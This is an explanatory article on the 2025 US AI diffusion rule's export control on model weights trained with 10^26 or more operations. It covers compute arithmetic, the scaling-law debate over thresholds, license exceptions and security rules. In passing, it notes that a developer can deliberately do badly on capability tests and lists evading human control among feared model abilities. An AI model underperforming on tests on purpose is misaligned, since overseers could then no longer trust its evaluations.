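# Export controls on AI model weights by training compute: the 2025 US AI diffusion rule

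## Model weights, training compute and the basics of US export control

In January 2025 the United States introduced the first export control on the weights of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who holds them can run the model. The control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department published on January 15. With some exceptions, it required a license to send abroad the weights of an unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. On May 12–13, 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026.

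Lawyers at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, traced the two May dates to two versions of one press release, a PDF dated May 12 and a web page posted on May 13 (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed legally in effect but unenforced for another eighteen months. The department removed it through a new rule on chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and confirmed there that it had never enforced the old one. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed most of the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights, but kept some provisions on chips.

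### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

An AI model is a program that runs its input through many mathematical operations in sequence. Its architecture, which engineers write as code, defines the operations and how they connect. The weights determine how much each intermediate result counts. In the simplest case, a single layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, one for each connection. Before training, the model's output is largely meaningless. Training runs large quantities of data through the model, measures the quality of the output, and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves.

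Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for a model with 500 billion weights takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, regarded this file as the part of a model most worth protecting. Developers often document their architectures publicly, and a competent rival can reverse engineer much of the rest, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Someone who steals the file needs only enough hardware to run the model, which is far less than it took to train it.

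Theft of this kind is also hard to undo, because the thief can copy the weights again and send them anywhere at once. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model's weights and might then have permanent access to everything the model can do. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments would do better to govern AI through chips, because trained models are easy to share, while chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. The diffusion rule controlled both chips and weights, though most of its text concerns chips. The control on weights covered models that had already been trained.

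Most people who use an advanced model never hold its weights. They use it through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its hosting company, which can refuse a request or close an account. Developers also build in safeguards against dangerous uses, such as help with making a biological weapon, and someone with the weights can remove these more easily. The rule therefore placed no new restrictions on API access. It would still have let a company pay to use a model whose weights could not be exported to its country.

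The developer of a *closed-weight* model has not published its weights, while anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight* model. The rule controlled only closed-weight models, and BIS decided that for the time being the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks.

### Training compute, and what 10^26 operations means

*Training compute* is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in operations per second.

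The operations fall at different points in a model's life. Suppose a company builds a programming assistant.

The company begins with *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Suppose this takes 9 × 10^25 operations. The model has now learned a great deal about code but is not much use as an assistant, so the company goes on to *post-training*, which covers all later training. It trains the model on examples of good answers (fine-tuning). It also gives the model many programming problems, runs the model's programs, and adjusts the weights in favor of the attempts that worked (reinforcement learning). Suppose post-training takes another 2 × 10^25 operations. The rule counted both stages, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is above the 10^26 threshold.

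When a customer asks the assistant to find a bug, the operations the model performs to produce its answer are *inference compute*. The weights no longer change at this stage. By BIS's arithmetic for a simple network, processing one piece of data takes about two operations per weight. If our model has 500 billion weights and writes 10,000 word fragments of reasoning before it answers, it uses roughly 10^16 operations. Training took about eleven billion times as many. Letting the model reason a hundred times longer might produce a much better answer, but its training compute, the figure that mattered for the rule, would stay at 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

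How large is 10^26 in practice? Assume a data-center chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other, so assume also that the developer gets 40 percent of the peak. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

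or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. A developer with 10,000 chips would need 289 days, about nine and a half months. With 30,000 chips it would need 96 days, and with 100,000 chips, 29 days. If the developer got only 30 percent of the peak, the run on 30,000 chips would stretch to 129 days.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that training advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips several months or more. On the assumptions above, that is right for the upper end of "thousands" but optimistic for the lower end, because 5,000 chips would take 19 months. In early 2025, only an organization with a very large data center could cross the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold was fixed, but chips get faster. Doubling a chip's speed halves these training times, so the same number of operations takes less hardware and less time each year.

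BIS described the training compute threshold as "more than" 10^26 operations in its introduction to the rule, but as "10^26 or more" in the regulation itself. The regulation is binding, though no developer is likely to train a model with exactly 10^26 operations.

### The vocabulary of export control

US export controls cover weapons and also *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions-based restrictions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items. Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiration date. The department exercises this authority through the *Export Administration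 Regulations* (EAR).

The EAR contain the *Commerce Control List*, which identifies each entry by an *Export Control Classification Number*, or ECCN. The diffusion rule added ECCN 4E091 for model weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which in export law means technical information, such as the blueprints for a machine, as distinct from equipment or software.

An exporter first checks whether an item is on the list and whether its entry requires a *license* for the country in question. A license is the government's written approval for a particular transaction. A *license exception* is a standing permission in the regulations to proceed without applying for a license if the transaction meets certain conditions. Only one exception was available for 4E091, and it was for companies from a small group of partner countries.

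Where no exception applies, the outcome depends on the review policy. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer. The difference matters commercially. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants still needed a license but had a better chance of getting one. For model weights, the diffusion rule set a presumption of denial for most of the world.

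The legal meaning of "export" is broader than the everyday one. Suppose a company in California has trained a closed-weight model above the compute threshold and copies the weights to its own data center in Ireland. This is an export, even though the company has sold nothing and the file has never left the company, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any transmission out of the United States, in any manner. If the company later copies the file from Ireland to Brazil, that is a *reexport*, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. US law thus still applies to the item after it has left the country. It also covers a handover from one party to another inside Brazil, which the regulations call an *in-country transfer*.

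A company can export technology without sending it abroad. If it gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen at its California office, the law treats this as a *deemed export* to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), letting someone inspect the technology can count as giving it to them if the inspection reveals it. A conversation can also count. Deemed exports cover technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form that a machine executes. BIS classed weights as technology; had it classed them as object code, a laboratory could have shared them with foreign staff inside the United States without making a deemed export. The diffusion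 rule waived the license requirement for deemed exports to people employed by companies from the United States and its listed partners.

An exclusion for published material shaped the whole control. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology and software that someone has made available to the public, without restrictions on passing it further, is "published" and falls outside the EAR. Posting it on an open website, placing it in a public library or distributing it at an open conference is enough. The exclusion is practical because a license requirement can do little to withhold what anyone can download. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning similarly that no one would have reason to steal them.

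Still, the government can override the exclusion. Some published encryption software remains under the regulations, as do files that a machine tool can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a firearm, even after they have been posted online. The government could have written a similar exception for the weights of powerful models. BIS chose not to in January 2025, but said that officials would continue to watch the risks.

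### The question of the threshold

BIS worried that a model could carry out a cyberattack or help a novice make a weapon. The rule measured training compute instead of these abilities. BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for performance, citing evidence that more compute tends to produce a better model when the architecture is held fixed. A developer sets its compute budget before training begins, so it knows early whether the rule will apply. Sastry and colleagues listed the ease of measuring and reporting compute among its main advantages for policy. They also warned that better algorithms and hardware could make such controls less effective, and that specialized models might be dangerous even when trained with little compute. BIS left room for better measures of capability if they became available.

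A training-compute threshold may miss dangerous models when developers add much of a model's capability after pre-training. Suppose a second company's programming assistant used 3 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 in post-training. Its total of 6 × 10^25 is well below the threshold. But if post-training adds more capability per operation than pre-training, this model may be better at programming and hacking than the first company's.

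If post-training works by using a lot of compute, a rule that counts every training operation will include it, and strong models will continue to exceed the threshold. Post-training that needs little compute is a harder problem, because a developer could then turn a harmless model into a dangerous one while barely raising its count. The count also excludes the compute a model uses for reasoning when it is run, and a foreign government that had obtained the weights could use as much of that compute as its own chips allowed.

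## How 10^26 operations became the threshold, 2022 to January 2025

The US government first used 10^26 operations as a threshold in October 2023, to determine which models had to be reported to it. Fifteen months later, the Commerce Department used the same number to decide which models needed an export license. In between, researchers argued over how much they could learn about a model from its operation count, and even the defenders of compute thresholds mostly wanted to use them to choose which models to examine.

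### From chip controls to reports on models

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses to send advanced AI chips, and certain machines for making them, to China. It wanted to keep foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI, which they could use for weapons design, faster military decisions and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the chip controls to more countries. It also began requiring a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

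Under these controls, whether a chip needed a license depended mainly on how fast it could calculate, and model weights had no entry of their own on the control list.

The count of training operations came from a different part of the government. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models. Each company had to report its training plans, who held the model weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The reporting requirement did not prohibit anyone from training a model or sending it abroad.

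The order defined the models it was concerned with as those whose abilities posed a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control. A company cannot know before training whether its model will fit that definition, so the order told Commerce to write technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until Commerce did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

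The order also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example has that peak and could reach 10^26 operations in about a month. The two thresholds therefore covered much the same companies.

### What scaling laws measure

The case for counting operations rests on *scaling laws*, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing the results. What these laws predict is a model's *loss*, a score for how badly it guesses the next piece of a text it has not seen before. In a simple version,

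loss = a × C^(−b),

where C is the training compute and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11 percent. The next tenfold increase takes 11 percent off what remains. Each improvement costs ten times as much as the last, but the pattern is regular enough for a developer to estimate a large model's loss from a series of small ones.

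The constants hold only for a particular architecture and training method. If one developer's method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, its model trained with 3.3 × 10^25 operations would match a rival's model at 10^26 but fall well below the threshold. Each developer would still get a better model by using more compute. The evidence BIS cited for its proxy was also limited to a given architecture and training method, but a legal threshold applies to every developer's architecture, including those not yet invented.

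Loss is also an imperfect measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the most detailed defense of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each of these correlations is loose. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly while the loss fell smoothly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether it helps defenders as much as attackers. Heim and Koessler concluded that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

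In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) objected most to inferring a model's capabilities from its loss. She argued that researchers had shown scaling laws to hold only for pre-training loss, often using fewer than 100 models, and that attempts to predict performance on actual tasks had given inconsistent results. The ability to write code improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities improved erratically. This is a problem for a threshold meant to catch both cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the relevant abilities may emerge at quite different amounts of compute.

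### The dispute of 2024

More broadly, Hooker objected that no government had explained its choice of number. The European Union's AI Act had set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and neither text gave a reason for its figure. She accepted that larger models carry some greater risks, such as producing more toxic text and leaking more private training data. But models far below either threshold already posed these risks.

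She also argued that small models were overtaking large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion weights rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Some of this came from better data and from distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. These examples are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they appear, because they compare numbers of weights, and a small model trained on a very large amount of data can use more compute than its size suggests. They do show that developers were quickly learning to get more from a model of a given size.

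Her more direct example was the order's threshold for biology, 10^23 operations. The model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded this by a factor of six, yet neither it nor comparable models appeared markedly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of a model's training data.

Hooker proposed replacing the fixed threshold with a moving one. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, chosen to match the risks they feared, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker headed a research lab, also suggested dynamic thresholds, along with clearer rules for counting operations. A ranking suits an annual audit better than an export license, because an exporter has to know whether it needs a license before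 it sends a file, and a model's rank can change whenever a competitor releases a better one.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds were for. In their scheme, regulators use compute as an initial filter to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the many that almost certainly are not. They then test those few and decide what to require. Compute suits this task because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. It also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming a rather optimistic rental price, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities. A developer can deliberately do badly on a capability test, but it cannot cut its compute without making its model worse, unless it finds a better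 method.

Heim and Koessler expected continuing improvements in methods to gradually weaken training compute as a proxy. They proposed reviewing the threshold every few months, but admitted that it was not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Improved algorithms are a reason to lower it, since less compute then produces the same capability. But the same improvements, along with cheaper chips, bring smaller companies within its scope, which is a reason to raise it. The problem remained in 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cited Hooker and called algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governance through compute.

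The two sides also disagreed about how to treat enhancements made after pre-training. Both cited estimates that these could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the low end, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26. Hooker took this as proof that counting training compute misses too much. Heim and Koessler answered that large models gain from the same techniques, so the ranking of models should mostly stay the same. They recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. That figure applied to models in 2024, before developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

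After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned whether regulation should depend on compute, the AI policy publication Transformer defended compute thresholds in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. The article argued that without some threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive safety tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. It conceded that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, might signal a shift away from training compute, and suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) later explained that counting inference is difficult because the total then depends on how someone uses the model.

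In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that the executive order had commissioned. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restricting them in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits.

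NTIA treated operation counts as a rough "first step" for finding models that deserved scrutiny, and warned that progress in algorithms and hardware could make any numerical measure outdated. The executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models, for example, included only those with at least tens of billions of weights, but within months Llama 3 8B, too small to qualify, was beating the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. NTIA also said that restrictions on access to models should require significant evidence of risk. Its report covered open-weight models, and BIS followed it by leaving those uncontrolled, but restricted exports of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

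### How BIS justified 10^26

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the 10^26 threshold in January 2025, it explained that a lower one would have had little practical effect. Companies already stored models trained with fewer operations in many countries, and foreign developers offered models of that class too, so a license requirement would have kept almost no one from getting them. BIS still said that these models had shown "concerning capabilities". It set the threshold at the point above which it thought a control could still work, which is not necessarily the point at which models become dangerous.

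BIS relied on a forecast to judge the danger of models above the threshold. It said technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. BIS cited no test results when it set the threshold. There had been little to test, because no one had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler.

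BIS explained why it did not choose 10^25, which partly answers Hooker's complaint that governments had never justified their thresholds. But its reasons would have supported 2 × 10^26 about equally well, which was also above the training compute of the models then in circulation.

The threshold also fitted BIS's existing controls on advanced chips. BIS held that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without those chips. The weights control was meant to stop countries that could not buy enough of them from obtaining finished weights instead, which would leave them no easy way to get a model of that size.

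BIS's practical argument implied that the threshold should rise over time, but the regulation fixed it at 10^26. BIS expected increasingly powerful models to keep appearing abroad, which would make controls on anything behind the frontier ineffective. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so the exemption would expand as open models improved. But a foreign company could pass 10^26 without affecting the exemption if it kept its weights private. Meanwhile, more American models would cross the threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) projected a median of 81 models above it worldwide by the end of 2028. BIS was open to replacing the measure but set no date for a review.

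### From a report to a presumption of denial

Crossing the threshold had much heavier consequences under the export rule than under the executive order. Suppose a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is excellent at translation and useless for making weapons. Under the order, its developer would have to send the government a report and some test results, which would take some staff time. Under the export rule, the developer would need a license before a bank headquartered in Brazil could run the model on its own servers, and officials would review the application with a presumption of denial. The bank might have to do without the weights because of the model's training compute, which is a poor measure of the risk this particular model poses.

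The opposite mistake, missing a dangerous model, also became more serious. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could break into computer networks on its own, the government might not hear about it from the developer under the order. Under the export rule, the developer could send the weights to the bank without a license under the new entry, and if someone stole them from the bank, nobody could get them back.

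Both critics and defenders of compute thresholds warned against using them in this way. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a post in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, considered them fine for getting the leading developers to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for any regulation that imposed costs on developers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argued that compute thresholds should not set the conditions for allowing a risky activity. Heim and Koessler argued that the cruder the proxy, the less costly and less final the requirement should be. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), published the month after the rule, saw little downside in using compute to decide who must register a model, but called for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt when limiting how developers may deploy one.

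BIS answered that even one diversion could do extreme harm, and that a presumption of denial would make officials examine the buyer and its security every time. A report is enough if the government can still act after reading it, but the government cannot recover stolen weights. Reviewing a license application is also a form of further scrutiny, so crossing the threshold did not by itself decide whether an export was allowed. Heim and Koessler had also allowed for stricter requirements where a threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies, as this one was in January 2025.

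But they wanted developers to be able to drop precautions that testing showed to be unnecessary. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer show that it does not. Under the American control, a developer with a harmless model above the threshold could use its test results to argue for a license, but not to remove the model from the control list.

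President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the milder use of the threshold, as a trigger for reporting requirements. The stricter export rule, published five days earlier, remained in the regulations.

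## Who needed a license to export model weights under the January 2025 rule

To find out whether it needed a license, an exporter of model weights had to check whether the control covered the weights, which country they were going to, where the recipient and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters, and whether the rule's one exception applied. If it did need a license, it then had to see how officials would review the application. The location of the headquarters mattered most. An American company could have stored its weights in most of the world without a license, while an Indian or Brazilian company would have faced a presumption of denial almost anywhere outside the United States. The Commerce Department dropped enforcement days before the May 15, 2025 compliance deadline, so no exporter ever had to go through these steps.

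### Destination and headquarters

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. An exporter did not need a license under this entry if the developer had published the weights, or if the model was weaker than the best model with published weights.

The license requirement applied to every destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS made it worldwide because Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips, and weights would be even easier to pass on. But it waived the requirement for recipients it considered low-risk.

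These were companies from the United States and 18 partners. Ten were EU members: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments acted to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. The list left out the other 17 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, as well as Israel, India and Singapore.

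BIS was strictest with Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), there were 22 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The rest of the world faced intermediate restrictions.

A company may operate in one country and have its headquarters in another, so an exporter had to trace the company's ownership to its *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of the chain. A Brazilian bank's branch in Tokyo counted as Brazilian for this purpose.

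### The exception for partner companies

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let a company export weights without applying for a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a listed destination. The recipient also had to be outside Macau and any arms-embargoed country, so even an American company could not use the exception to send weights to its own office in Shanghai. Finally, the recipient had to keep the weights in a facility that met BIS's security requirements.

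The same exception was narrower for chips, because the recipient had to be located in a listed destination as well as headquartered in one. Chip buyers also had to sign a certification, which BIS did not require of companies receiving weights.

The regulation accepted a headquarters *or* an ultimate parent in a listed destination, so a company based in Paris with a Chinese parent would seem to have qualified. BIS made clear in its introduction to the rule that such a company did not qualify, but it did not say so in the paragraph on weights.

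Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet the security requirements, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. The data center had to follow the standard the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server core could not have windows. The data center also needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country could enter unescorted.

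Other requirements concerned the weights themselves. The operator had to keep them on machines that no other organization used, and to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to them. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. To see what this means, take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, and

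10^12 ÷ (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

That is roughly ten thousand words of plain text per second. A chatbot answering thousands of customers at once could easily exceed that rate, so a commercial service would normally have needed the narrow API. An ordinary one-gigabit office connection with no limit could transfer the whole file out in a little over two hours.

BIS required no license for deemed exports to the "permanent regular employees" of companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed destination. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a laboratory in San Francisco could therefore work with the weights without a license, but a visiting researcher employed by a university in Beijing would have needed one. The exemption covered only access, so an employee who carried a copy of the weights to Beijing would have made an ordinary export.

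### How BIS would have reviewed an application

An exporter that could not use the exception had to apply for a license. BIS contradicted itself about how it would review applications. It first announced, in the introduction, a presumption of denial for "every license application" involving the weights of these models. On the next page, it said that officials would presume approval for destinations on the list and denial for all others.

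The regulation matches neither account. Section 742.6(b)(14) sets a presumption of denial for end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are outside the listed destinations. It sets no presumption for anyone else and does not mention the export's destination. Japan is a listed destination, so by BIS's second account officials would lean toward approval for the Brazilian bank's Tokyo branch, but under the regulation they would lean toward denial because the bank is Brazilian.

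Law firms disagreed in their client summaries about how the rule treated license applications for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) described a presumption of denial for all applications. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described a presumption of approval for the listed countries and companies based there, and of denial everywhere else. Perkins Coie correctly described a presumption of denial for recipients from outside the listed destinations.

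The confusion would have affected few applications, because most companies from listed destinations could use the exception. They needed a license only if their facility was not secure enough or if they wanted to store the weights in an embargoed country. An American company that applied to send weights to its own office in Shanghai would have faced no presumption of denial under section 742.6(b)(14), although BIS could still have refused the license.

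### Japan, Brazil and a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore

Suppose an American laboratory has trained a closed-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations, more powerful than any open one.

The laboratory first copies the weights to its own servers in Japan to give customers there faster answers. The license requirement applies to this export, but the laboratory can use the exception because it is American and Japan is not under embargo. From January 15, 2026, its Japanese data center has to meet the security requirements. If it does, the laboratory can send the weights without asking BIS.

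The answer is the same if the laboratory does this in Brazil. Brazil is not on the list, but the recipient is still an American company. If a Brazilian bank asks for a copy to run on its own servers, the exception does not apply, and BIS reviews the license application with a presumption of denial. Handing over the file inside Brazil would also require a license, because the requirement covers transfers within a country. It is unclear whether the exception applies if the laboratory rents its servers from a Brazilian data center company. The exception depends on which entity is "obtaining" the weights, and BIS did not explain whether a company obtains weights by storing them for a customer.

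A firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent could not have used the exception, because neither company was headquartered in a listed destination. It would have needed a license, and BIS would have presumed denial. A wholly Singaporean firm would have faced the same presumption, because for weights BIS distinguished between companies from listed destinations and all others.

Chinese ownership mattered more for chips than for model weights. The rule gave Singaporean firms a chip quota but presumed denial for Chinese-owned ones. That distinction outlasted the rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China still needed a license for advanced chips wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

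The laboratory could still have put the weights in its own Singapore data center under the exception and sold the Chinese-owned firm API access, since the rule added no restriction on such access.

### Weights trained abroad

The control also covered weights that had never been in the United States. A *foreign direct product rule* extends US export law to goods or technology made abroad with controlled American technology or equipment. BIS already had such a rule for advanced chips, so US law could apply to a chip made in Taiwan. The diffusion rule added one for weights trained abroad on controlled chips. It treated the data center as a plant, the chips as "major components" of that plant, and the weights as its product.

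A French laboratory that trained a model above the threshold in France, on chips of this kind, would have needed a US license to give the weights to a customer in India, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The laboratory could have shared the weights with a German company under the exception if the German facility was secure enough. BIS had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. If it was also right that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, the rule would have covered most of the world's closed-weight models above the threshold.

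Enforcing this requirement would have been much harder, because a Chinese developer that had trained its model on smuggled chips would have had little reason to apply to BIS for a license before sending the weights to a partner in Shenzhen.

A drafting error made the rule more confusing. For the review policy on foreign-made weights, BIS referred readers to section 742.6(b)(10), which covers chips and their quotas, although it explained elsewhere that foreign-made weights would get the same treatment as American ones.

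In a note to the rule, BIS stated that foreign-made weights remained covered after fine-tuning, quantization (storing each weight less precisely to save space) or other such changes. This applied regardless of the type of chip used for the further training. Otherwise, someone might have modified a controlled model on ordinary chips and argued that the result was a new product, made without controlled equipment.

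### Cloud companies and red flag 28

A foreign company could also train a new model on rented computers in the United States. Suppose the American subsidiary of an Indian company rents chips from a cloud provider in Virginia and trains a model above the threshold. When the provider hands over the weights, both parties are in the United States, so no export occurs. But the subsidiary can then quickly send the weights to its parent abroad.

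BIS added a new entry, number 28, to its "red flags", a list of circumstances that should make a company suspect a violation of export law. It applied when a cloud company helped train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations. The provider was to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. BIS warned that a provider might otherwise have aided and abetted a violation.

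ArentFox Schiff thought this could be a "vast expansion" of the regulations, since it affected training services that American companies sold to customers inside the United States. The red flag was milder than that suggests, because it did not require a license for the training and a customer could answer that it would keep the weights in the country. The warning about aiding and abetting probably mattered more, since it might have led a cautious provider to turn such customers away.

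BIS restricted the training of controlled models abroad. Foreign companies that received chips under the exception had to promise not to rent them to customers from outside the listed destinations for training such models, unless BIS authorized it.

### Why BIS left API access alone

BIS wanted people around the world to keep benefiting from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in a few secure places. A Brazilian bank can use an API to access the same model as a bank in New York. But it cannot run the model on its own premises or change the weights, and it depends on a supplier that might withdraw the service.

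BIS also wrote that data centers it had approved abroad could offer API access, and that it would prohibit this only if the United States imposed equivalent restrictions on domestic computers. Customers could otherwise have avoided the prohibition by connecting to a data center in the United States.

A weakness of this approach is that it does not restrict distillation. A Chinese company could open an API account through its subsidiary in Singapore, submit a million programming problems and train a model on the answers. The company would obtain some of the stronger model's abilities, but the weights would stay on the American laboratory's servers and no one would export an item under 4E091. The rule's provisions on synthetic data might have increased the new model's count of training operations, but this affected only whether the new model's own weights needed a license and did not stop the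 company from collecting the answers.

The security requirements obliged operators that had to use a narrow API to secure it against "model extraction attacks", a term that security researchers use both for copying a model's behavior through its answers and for stealing its weights. But this requirement applied only to facilities abroad, so the rule did not impose it on a laboratory serving the same customers from the United States.

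Distillation is a worse way to copy a model than theft. The company needs chips to train its own model, which will usually be weaker than the original, and the laboratory may notice the unusual traffic and cut it off. Restricting all API access to prevent distillation would have taken the models away from the foreign users BIS wanted to keep. BIS could have taken the milder step of telling developers to find out who owned their largest API customers, as it told cloud companies to do for customers training large models.

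By November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had become stricter about remote access to chips. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said that companies should not be able to get around the bureau's chip controls by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a license for chips when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, or about 760 high-end chips at the conversion rate Perkins Coie used for the 2025 quotas.

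## How the rule counted training operations, fine-tuning and synthetic data

Usually only a model's developer had the information to work out whether the model had crossed the threshold of 10^26 training operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the method in three technical notes to ECCN 4E091. The calculation was one line for a model trained on ordinary text. It was much harder for a model trained on another model's output, because BIS sometimes required developers to include the operations used to train the other model.

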